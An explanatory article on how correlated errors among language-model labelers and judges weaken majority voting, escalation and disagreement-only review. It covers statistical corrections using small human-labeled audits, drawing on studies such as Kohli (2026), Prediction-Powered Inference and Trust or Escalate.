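A team that doubts one model's labels can take the majority label from several models. This helps only if the models make their mistakes on different items. Suppose three models label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, and each gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, two or more models will be wrong on about 10 answers, so the majority is right on about 90. If all three get the same 20 wrong, the majority is right on 80, and the second and third models add cost but no accuracy. The majority can even be less accurate than each model alone. If exactly two models are wrong on each of 30 answers, every model can still be right on 80, but the majority is right on only 70.

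### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. Interviewing five members of one household yields less information than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. The same correction works for a panel of models. For each model, write a 1 for every item where its label differs from the reference label and a 0 for every other item. Then compute the correlation between each pair of models' lists and take the mean over all pairs, $\bar{\rho}$. With $k$ models, the variance of the panel's average is $1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}$ times what it would be if their errors were independent. Dividing $k$ by that factor gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent labelers would carry as much information:

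$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Nine models with a mean correlation of 0.391 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or about 2.18, effective votes. Five such models have 1.95 and a hundred have 2.52. The limit for any number of such models is 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

If two models each get 30 of 100 yes-or-no labels wrong and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.391, they will both be wrong on about 17 items. That is nearly twice the 9 expected if their mistakes were independent.

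The effective number of votes measures how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to, not how often its majority is right. Nine people who label by tossing coins have nine effective votes, even though their labels are no more accurate than chance.

### Nine models with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) obtained the figure of 0.391 by testing nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the labeler reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, the labeler picks the more plausible of two explanations. Earlier researchers had collected labels from 100 people for every item, and Kohli used the most common label as the reference.

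| Dataset | Effective votes, nine models | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best single model | Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody can tell which model is best without reference labels. A team without them may still want a panel to protect against picking a bad model. The panel falls further short of the last column, which shows Kohli's simulation of what the majority would achieve if each model kept its own pattern of mistakes but made them independently of the others. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points below the simulated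 one.

All nine models were right on 290 of the MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right, compared with 63.1% on the other 681 items. Unanimity is therefore evidence that a label is right, but 9.1% of the unanimous labels were wrong, whereas independent errors would have made about 0.02% of them wrong.

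Using models from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar at 0.60. A smaller panel of the best model from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes. Changing the prompt wording, reordering the labels or making the answers more random left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighted voting and a standard method for estimating each labeler's reliability recovered at most 11% of the gap. Weighting models by their error correlations recovered about 21% on one dataset but made the labels worse on another.

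Kohli also reports that panels of people have 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, around twice the figures for models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 on file and treating the labelers as interchangeable. The difference between ten people and nine models hardly matters, since at the same correlations nine people would have about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 effective votes. A bigger problem is that independent carelessness raises the score just as independent judgment does. The reference label also came from the same 100 people, so on an item that they split 55 to 45, nearly half of the simulated labels differ from the reference at random, which looks like independence. The comparison shows that people spread their answers more widely than models do, but it is weaker evidence that a human panel is more accurate.

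### More accurate models err more alike

Two larger projects measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

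Random picks are an easy baseline to beat, because good test writers include a wrong option that tempts people. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. In the Helm data, the fitted rate for two models of average accuracy from different companies is 60%. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

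*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure that accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa with different inputs. The observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws one at random from its own probabilities. The chance agreement is the same figure for two independent models that are equally accurate. Suppose each question has four options and both models put 70% on the right answer on average. Independent models would both draw the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and the same wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3/3, so the chance agreement is 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.70, the models' similarity is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

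Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. Question difficulty doesn't explain much of this trend. If strong models failed together only on hard questions, where a single wrong answer may look plausible, similarity should have been much higher on those questions than on easy ones, but it was only slightly higher.

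The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for preference labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models worth 1.41 independent votes. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20.

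The better models still share fewer mistakes in total. At these rates, two small models are both wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two large ones on about 5%. But when one large model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, so a second large model is a poor check on the first.

Mixing strong and weak models raises the effective number of votes without reliably improving the labels. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to a panel of six large ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three newest models reached 93.3% by themselves. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges that strongly favored one position on the page had backed the losing answer. As the reversed share rose to 20%, the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0,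 even though the majority became less reliable. A low average correlation can hide a group of models that outvotes the rest, as in the example of three models that err two at a time.

Shared mistakes also distort the grades that models give to other models, because a model judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In tests by Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. For all nine judges in the study, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A developer who avoids using a model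 to grade itself can therefore still get inflated grades if the judge is closely related to the graded model, or is unrelated but makes the same mistakes.

### Escalating from one model to another

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested escalation from a cheap judge to stronger ones. The cheap judge, Jev, is a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The stronger judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four judges graded the same 5,003 items from nine sets, which included chemistry answers, health advice, essays by English learners and chatbot conversations.

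The researchers first took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales. The three other models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the models' errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%. That baseline is high because it is calculated from how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already allows for a general habit of grading harshly. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors. When Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, replaced Jev, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

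These repeats limit what escalation can achieve. The combined pipeline differs from the stronger judge only on the items that Jev keeps, so

$$\text{gain over the stronger judge} = \text{share kept} \times (\text{Jev's accuracy} - \text{stronger judge's accuracy})$$

with both accuracies measured on the kept items. On one set of chatbot replies, Jev kept 85.5% of the items and was 7.6 points more accurate on them than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the pipeline beat that model by 6.5 points. But Gemini 3.8 Flash alone was more accurate than the pipeline. Escalation beats the best single judge only if the cheap judge is right on enough items that the best one gets wrong, and Jev had few of those.

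Pipelines that started with Jev and escalated to the three cheaper models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge on each set. That figure is optimistic because the researchers used the human labels to choose the confidence threshold. In the main test, they set thresholds on half of the data and checked them on the other half. The largest gain was then 1.5 points, and the pipeline did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. Escalating to the more expensive models gained at most 1.7 points over the best judge in either price group.

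Escalation did save money. The three cheaper models cost 16 to 325 times as much to run as Jev, and on seven of the nine sets a pipeline could match the best of them for less than half its price. That may justify escalation for a team with a tight budget. Replacing the stronger model with a physician would probably improve the labels on uncertain items, but the physician would still never see Jev's confident errors.

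### Wrong labels and missing instructions

All these studies count a label as an error when it differs from a reference label. If the reference is wrong, or depends on a convention that the models never received, the models can all read the item correctly and still be counted as wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe a criterion that asked whether a chatbot's reply made good use of a supplied fact. In 18 cases the data contained no fact, yet the human raters passed all 18. Jev gave 16 of them a failing grade, and the three larger models each failed 12 or 13, which is the more sensible reading of the criterion. In another example, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it described LED televisions as creating images with light-emitting diodes. Every model marked it down. DeepSeek's stated reason was that these sets are LCD screens with LED lights behind them.

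Jev and the three larger models graded the English learners' essays well below the trained raters, which suggests that the models lacked a convention the raters used. The raters may have been comparing the essays with those of other learners, while the models had only phrases such as "some errors in grammar and usage" and a top level described as "native-like facility." But the Decider came close to the raters with the same text, so the missing convention can't be the whole explanation.

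Of Jev's 72 most confident errors in datasets with several raters per item, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. The 96.0% is therefore good evidence that the models judge alike but much weaker evidence that they are mistaken, and the study can't separate shared judgment from shared error.

Kohli had 100 human labels per item, which show how disputed each item is. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 people had agreed, the nine models had 2.67 effective votes, compared with 2.18 overall. Unclear items therefore account for only a small part of the overlap, but they account for much more of the worst failures. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data with the most human disagreement and five from the third with the least. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same label as the panel, so many of these "errors" were minority readings.

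The models in that study also received a one-line prompt that didn't define "entailment," "neutral" or "contradiction." In about half of the 51 failures, the panel chose "contradiction" and most people did not, which a clearer guideline might have prevented. But the prompt can't be the only cause of the shared mistakes, since the nine models had just 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, which used a different task and instructions.

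Answer keys avoid disputes about guidelines, but they contain mistakes too, which distort measurements of strong models most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer in the key. Those 20 make up about 5% of the apparent errors of a weak model that gets 400 other questions wrong, but a third of those of a strong model that gets 40 others wrong, and every other strong model shares them. Faulty keys could therefore produce part of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report, and the check on question difficulty doesn't rule this out.

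Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping 10% of the reference labels at random. The mean error correlation among their ten small judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. This suggests that label noise has little effect on the correlation between judges that are wrong on more than a third of the pairs, but the effect could be much larger for the best models. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong and three models make independent mistakes on 3.3% of the pairs, each model will appear to be 92% accurate and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.56, the same figures as for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

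This doesn't prove that RewardBench has so many bad labels. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same three models were right 71% of the time with a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels alone would explain those figures only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and random labeling errors are unlikely to be that common. But the same result could occur if the models and the human labelers consistently disagree about what counts as safe, which a developer would need to know whichever side is right.

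The cleanest evidence that models share real mistakes comes from claims that are clearly true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two." In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave such claims to 15 open models of very different sizes. After they corrected for a tendency to answer yes, two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, and their errors correlated at about 0.25. How much of the very high overlap among the best models is real remains uncertain, because wrong reference labels distort the measurement most when models make few errors.

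### What people miss when they review only disagreements

To save human time, a team may have two models label everything and send a person only the items on which they differ. Shared mistakes never reach that person. Gorbett and colleagues give the arithmetic for yes-or-no labels. If the models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of items on which both are wrong is

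$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each model gets 1,000 of 10,000 labels wrong:

| Error correlation | Items both models get wrong | Share of one model's errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.20 | 280 | 72% |
| 0.39 | about 450 | 55% |
| 0.56 | about 600 | 40% |

Using models from different families may not reduce shared mistakes much. When Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdicts from its internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. The models' own error rates mattered about as much to this share as the correlation did.

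A larger panel reveals more of its mistakes but gives people more items to review. The majority in Kohli's MNLI test was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. Reviewing every item with at least one dissenting model would have exposed 251 of those errors, but a person would have had to label 681 items. Reviewing only items with two or more dissenters would have reduced the work to 503 items and missed 67 errors. Missed errors can also lean in one direction. If every model grades learners' essays too low, the essays on which they agree will carry the full bias into the final data, as the concentrated errors did in the simulated drug study.

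Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes without human labels. If two models each accept both a claim and its opposite, each has made a mistake. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The method needs claims with a clear opposite, and it can't find mistakes that the models make consistently.

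For the rest, the team needs a random audit, so that people also label items on which every model agrees. Even a small audit can reveal a serious problem. At the 9.1% error rate of the unanimous MNLI labels, a person who checks 30 of them has a 94% chance of finding at least one error. People should label these items without seeing the models' labels, so that they don't copy the models' mistakes. The same sample can show how correlated the models' errors are, which the team also needs to know before it uses Bayesian rules to decide whether another model's check is worth buying. Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted labels for measuring this correlation, and Kohli's estimate stabilized at 200 to 300.

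When a blind label contradicts a unanimous panel, a second person should look at the item before anyone counts it as a model error. Without that check, the LED answer and the replies that failed to use a fact nobody had supplied would have been counted as model errors.

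## What a small human-labeled sample can correct

A few hundred human labels on a random sample can correct a model's bias when the goal is to estimate an average, as in the earlier example of unsafe chatbot answers.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and marks 30% as toxic. People then label a random 500 of them without seeing the model's labels. The model marked 8% of the 500 as toxic when the person did not (false positives) and missed another 2% that the person marked as toxic (false negatives). The model's rate is therefore 6 points too high in the sample, so the better estimate for the whole collection is 24%.

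Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how precise such an estimate is. Let $f_i$ be the model's label for comment $i$ and $y_i$ the person's, with 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. The true average is the average of $f$ plus the average of $y - f$. The team knows the first part for all $N$ comments and estimates the second from the $n$ comments in the audit:

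$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audit}} (y_i - f_i)$$

Because the audit is random, the estimate is right on average however biased the model is. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

In the example, $y - f$ is −1 on 8% of comments, +1 on 2% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The standard error is therefore √(0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

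| Basis of the estimate | Toxic share | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human labels alone | 24% | 1.9 points | 20.3% to 27.7% |
| Model labels plus correction | 24% | 1.5 points | 21.1% to 26.9% |

The model's estimate has the narrowest interval but is 6 points off. Labeling a million more comments with the same model would narrow the interval further without moving the estimate toward 24%.

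Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator." *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a newer version with an adjustable weight λ on the model's labels, which we can rewrite as

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \text{human average in the audit} + \lambda \times (\text{model average overall} - \text{model average in the audit})$$

If the model marks only 27% of the audited comments as toxic, compared with 30% overall, the audit probably drew too few toxic comments, so the formula raises the human average to compensate. This adjustment is the source of the extra precision. Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 removes the model's labels from the estimate.

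The best λ in the example is about 0.67, which lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. The 500 human labels are then as informative as about 1,100 would be alone, compared with about 850 under the original correction. The choice of λ matters more for rare categories. If only 2% of comments are toxic and the model has 3% false positives and 1% false negatives, the original correction is less precise than the human labels alone, but a well-chosen λ avoids that loss.

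### What the audit has to look like

Suppose the team audits only comments that the model marked as toxic. It finds that 27% of those labels are wrong and lowers the estimate to 22%. The true figure is 24%, because the model also missed 200 toxic comments that the audit could not include.

The chances don't have to be equal, but the team has to know them, and none can be zero. That is the condition for design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues that *Large Language Model Hacking* describes and tests. It gives every item a corrected value:

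$$\tilde{y}_i = f_i + \frac{\text{audited}_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)$$

where $\text{audited}_i$ is 1 for audited items and 0 for others, and $\pi_i$ is the item's chance of being audited. In the toxicity example that chance is 1 in 20. Comments outside the audit keep the model's label. A false positive in the audit gets 1 − 20, or −19, and a false negative gets 0 + 20, because each error found stands for 20 in the collection. The values add up to 3,000 − 40 × 20 + 10 × 20, or 2,400, which is again 24% of 10,000. Researchers can use them in a regression in place of the missing human labels.

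Correcting an overall average doesn't correct a comparison between groups. In Yang and Wang's simulated drug records, one labeler's missed side effects shrank a 20-point difference to about 8 points. Adding the average correction of about 6 points to both groups would leave that difference unchanged. The team needs a separate correction for each group, or a regression on the corrected values. Auditing 250 records from each group would bring the estimated difference back to about 20 points, with a standard error of about 2.3.

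The team also has to settle the prompt before it uses the audit. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the model's predictions don't depend on the audited labels. If a team rewrites its prompt until the model does well on those 500 comments, the audit will understate the errors on the other 9,500. An audit of January's comments may also not reflect the model's error rate on June's.

A value of −19 helps to get a total right, but it makes no sense as a training label. The team also can't fix the individual labels by lowering the total. Changing 600 of the 3,000 toxic labels at random would bring the toxic share to exactly 24%, but it would fix about 160 errors and create about 440 new ones, so accuracy would fall from 90% to about 87%. A classifier trained on the collection would learn from those errors, even though the published average was right.

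### Choosing which items people label

Since items can have unequal chances of going to a person, a team can label more of the items the model is likely to get wrong. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label each text and state the probability that its label was right. As human labels came in, the researchers trained a small program to predict the model's errors from its stated confidence. For yes-or-no labels, a text's chance of going to a person was proportional to the square root of its predicted error rate.

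In the toxicity example, suppose the model is confident about 8,000 comments and wrong on 4% of them, and unsure about 2,000 and wrong on 34%. The square roots of these error rates are 0.20 and 0.58, so an unsure comment is about three times as likely to go to a person. Of the 500 human labels, about 290 go to confident comments and 210 to unsure ones. To keep the estimate unbiased, each error found among the confident comments counts as about 28 errors, and each one among the unsure comments as about 9. The variance of the correction is about a quarter lower than with uniform random sampling.

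Unlike in escalation, the model's confident errors can still enter the sample, and they get a large weight when they do.

The researchers tested the method on five quantities with 500 human labels each. They also built intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone. These intervals should have contained the result from the full human-labeled data 90% of the time. A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels with the method were as useful as 650 without it.

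| Quantity | Model-only intervals containing the right answer | Gain from the plain correction | Gain from the confidence-driven method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 52% | −17% | 30% |
| Effect of words such as "we" on politeness | 69% | −8% | 319% |
| Link between affirming words and concern about global warming | 0% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 2% | 21% | 30% |
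| Share of right-leaning news texts | 90% | 61% | 64% |

On global warming, GPT-4o's labels led to the opposite conclusion from the human labels, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more there (a kappa of 0.57) than on politeness or political bias. The last two columns don't isolate the benefit of choosing texts by confidence, because the confidence-driven method also tuned λ. The plain correction fixed λ at 1, which probably explains the two losses.

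If the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors, using it to choose texts can be worse than choosing them at random. Tuning λ ensures only that the model's labels don't make the estimate worse for a given choice of texts.

### How often model labels lead to false conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often uncorrected model labels lead to wrong conclusions in typical social science. They collected 37 labeling tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is left- or right-wing, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than another's. A conclusion counted as wrong if the human labels for the same texts led to a different one.

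The best models led to wrong conclusions 31% of the time and the smallest ones 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o, 26% of the comparisons without a difference in the human labels appeared to have one. Where there was a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. When its labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

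Some of these errors are weak evidence of a problem with the models. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts a wrong conclusion, although a second sample of human-labeled texts might easily have given a p-value above 0.05 too. Error rates peaked at about 70% near the 0.05 threshold but stayed substantial far from it, so borderline results aren't the whole explanation. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better on many of the tasks.

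The usual signs of quality gave little protection against wrong conclusions. On one task with 93% accuracy, measured by a score that balances the categories, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human labelers didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions, and neither passing the alternative annotator test nor careful prompting ruled them out. A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false result by choosing among models and prompts, because for 94% of the comparisons without a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant one.

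Replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever they existed, and changing nothing else, left false positives at 30–38%. Using 100 human labels alone reduced them to about 10%, and the confidence-driven method reached the intended 5% with the same number. But the corrected estimates missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. Much of this increase occurs because the corrected intervals reflect the actual uncertainty, while an analysis that treats thousands of biased labels as if they were correct easily finds differences, whether or not they are real.

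In the paper's most surprising result, 1,000 human labels alone did better on average than any method that used a model, giving wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. This seems to conflict with the gains that Gligorić and colleagues found. But the test favored human labels, because the researchers judged every method by whether it matched the conclusion from the full set of human labels, and on some tasks the 1,000 labels made up more than half of that set. Design-based supervised learning also lacks the tuned weight that protects against unhelpful model labels. Even so, the result is a good reason to report the human-only estimate beside the corrected one. If the two intervals are about equally wide, the model has added little.

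### Judging a model as good as the judge

Corrections save the least human work in grading new models, which may be where developers most want to save it. When a judge is weaker than the models it grades, its uncorrected scores can even reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Each of those extra correct answers is marked wrong because it differs from the judge's. Where a model and the judge are both wrong, they have given the same answer, so the model is marked right. Model A therefore scores 95 and Model B scores 85, although B is better by 10 points.

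Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general version of this reversal and then ask how much a correction can help. Even with unlimited judge scores, the human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their actual number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Their main theorem is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

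Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe, and a judge is also wrong on 100. In the best case for the correction, the judge flags all 100 unsafe answers and 100 safe ones. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so each human label adds as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 unsafe answers and flags 50 safe ones, it flags the right number of answers, but each human label is equivalent to only 1.25. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with people 90% of the time, but it would save no human labels.

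The theorem assumes that both the person and the judge score answers yes or no, that people label a simple random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the method treats the judge as a black box. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the human scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds. That upper limit makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

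The possible saving in human labels is larger when the judge is more accurate than the model, rising to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. A judge that checks a proof with a computer program, or grades an old and weak model, can therefore save much more. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores helps somewhat, but a similar factor-of-two limit still applies to prediction-powered inference. Sampling separately from different kinds of question can also help, though it rarely gained more than a factor of two over human labels sampled the same way.

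In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, the achievable saving was usually less than a factor of two. Most exceptions involved a leading model judging a much weaker one. Judges have improved since, but so have the models they grade, so the theorem still applies when a developer's newest model is at least as good as any available judge.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers can make one model look 5 points better than it is and another 5 points worse. Without further information, its scores can't reliably order two models that are less than 10 points apart.

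### A guarantee for the labels a model keeps

Training data needs good individual labels. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a model label only the items on which it is confident enough, and sets the confidence threshold so that those labels agree with human labels at a rate the user chooses.

Suppose a team wants a model to agree with human labels at least 90% of the time. It collects human labels for 500 items and starts with a strict confidence threshold. The model labels 200 of the items and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The true disagreement rate could be higher, so the team computes an upper limit with 90% confidence. The limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With a looser threshold, the model labels 300 items and disagrees with people on 25. That is 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the team keeps the stricter threshold. Items below the threshold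 go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and items that no model is confident about get no model label.

The confidence score matters because a poor one leaves few items above the threshold. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was badly overconfident in its stated confidence and in the probabilities it gave to its answers. They did better by prompting the model five times, each with examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the results.

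| Task | Target agreement | Items labeled by a model | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 56% | 91% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63% | 91% |

The last column is close to the intended 90%. In the second task, GPT-4's labels matched human labels only 78% of the time when it labeled every item. Setting the threshold by the observed error rate, without the upper limit, met the target in only about half of the trials with GPT-4.

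The guarantee covers only agreement with the human majority, which can be wrong, and only on average across the items that models label. If models label 6,000 items with a target of 90% agreement, the target allows up to 600 disagreements, all of which could concern medical advice. A team that cares about medical advice needs a separate calibration set for it. The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set, although it held up when the researchers calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another.

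People still had to label about 40% of the items in these tests, and those were the harder ones. In a sample of chatbot comparisons, an average of 82% of labelers chose the majority answer on items the models declined, compared with 90% on the others. A single human label is less decisive on the declined items, so a team may need several people to label each one.

### Why repeated checks can add nothing

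Asking another model to check a doubtful label seems like a cheap alternative, but Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyze when this fails. Suppose a model labeler prefers the long, friendly answer to the warfarin question. There is a 60% chance that the label is right and a 40% chance that it is wrong and the labeler chose it because of a bias toward long answers. The team asks a second model whether it supports the label.

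If the team assumes that checks are independent, it might expect a checker to support a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%. After one supporting check, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.86$$

A second supporting check raises this to 0.96, and the team accepts the label.

But suppose the checkers share the bias toward long answers, so that they also support the wrong label 80% of the time. The first check then gives

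$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = 0.60$$

The second check gives 0.60 again, as would any further check. Support is equally likely under both explanations, so it isn't evidence for either.

A fresh label from someone without the bias breaks the tie between the model and the first label. If a person who hasn't seen the first label would choose the right answer 80% of the time, agreement with the model raises the probability that the model is right to 0.86, and disagreement lowers it to 0.27. If the person shares part of the bias and would pick the long answer 60% of the time when it is wrong, agreement raises the probability only to 0.67.

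The full model in *JABER* also includes the possibility that the label is wrong and there is no bias, which checks can rule out. If the label starts with a 60% chance of being right and the bias has an independent 40% chance of being present, repeated checks can raise the probability that the label is right to about 69%, but no higher. The exact tie requires a bias of a particular strength, but each check still adds very little when the cases are nearly tied. If the bias is stronger than the checkers' ability to recognize a right label, a team that ignores the bias becomes more and more certain of a wrong label as checks accumulate.

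Yang and colleagues turned this analysis into a program that decides whether to accept a label, check it again, get a new one or send it to a final judge. In simulations, it reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by about 5% on average, compared with a version that tracked the bias and the label's correctness separately. The gain was modest even though the simulated data followed the program's assumptions. When errors were assigned a low cost, the program often accepted more wrong labels than the alternatives did, because checking cost more than it saved. To use the program, a team would also need to estimate the strength of the shared bias, which requires human labels without that bias.

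### When the human labels share the model's errors

All these methods treat the human labels as the standard, so they work only if those labels don't repeat the model's errors. Suppose the people who audit the 10,000 comments can see the model's labels, and follow them in half of the cases where the model is wrong. They then record 4% false positives and 1% false negatives instead of 8% and 2%, which moves the corrected rate from 24% to 27%. This estimate is further from the truth, but it looks more precise because the people and the model disagree less. The standard error falls from 1.5 points to 1.1, and the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 29%.

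The same contamination would make a model pass a looser threshold in *Trust or Escalate* and make a judge look more useful in the formula from Dorner and colleagues. People tend to copy a model's suggestions when they see them, and blind labeling prevents this. But crowd workers may still ask a chatbot for the answer, and a badly worded guideline can mislead both people and models.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examines whether a team can measure how much a reference set is contaminated by errors it shares with the judges. In the paper's model, each judge's score is the sum of true quality, an error that all the judges share, and noise. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the shared error a variance of 0.8. Two judges' scores then have a covariance of 1.8, while a judge and a clean reference set have a covariance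 of 1. The difference, 0.8, is the variance of the shared error. If the reference set contains some of the same error, its covariance with the judges might be 1.2, and the team would underestimate the shared error's variance as 0.6.

At least two judges and two reference sets provide enough covariances to estimate how contaminated each set is, even if neither is clean. But the method assumes a single source of shared error, and it can't separate true quality from a bias that affects every judge and every reference set equally. Sunkavalli tried it on a panel of human raters and a panel of models from six providers. Both panels failed a preliminary test of the assumptions, so the method hasn't yet produced a valid estimate from real data.

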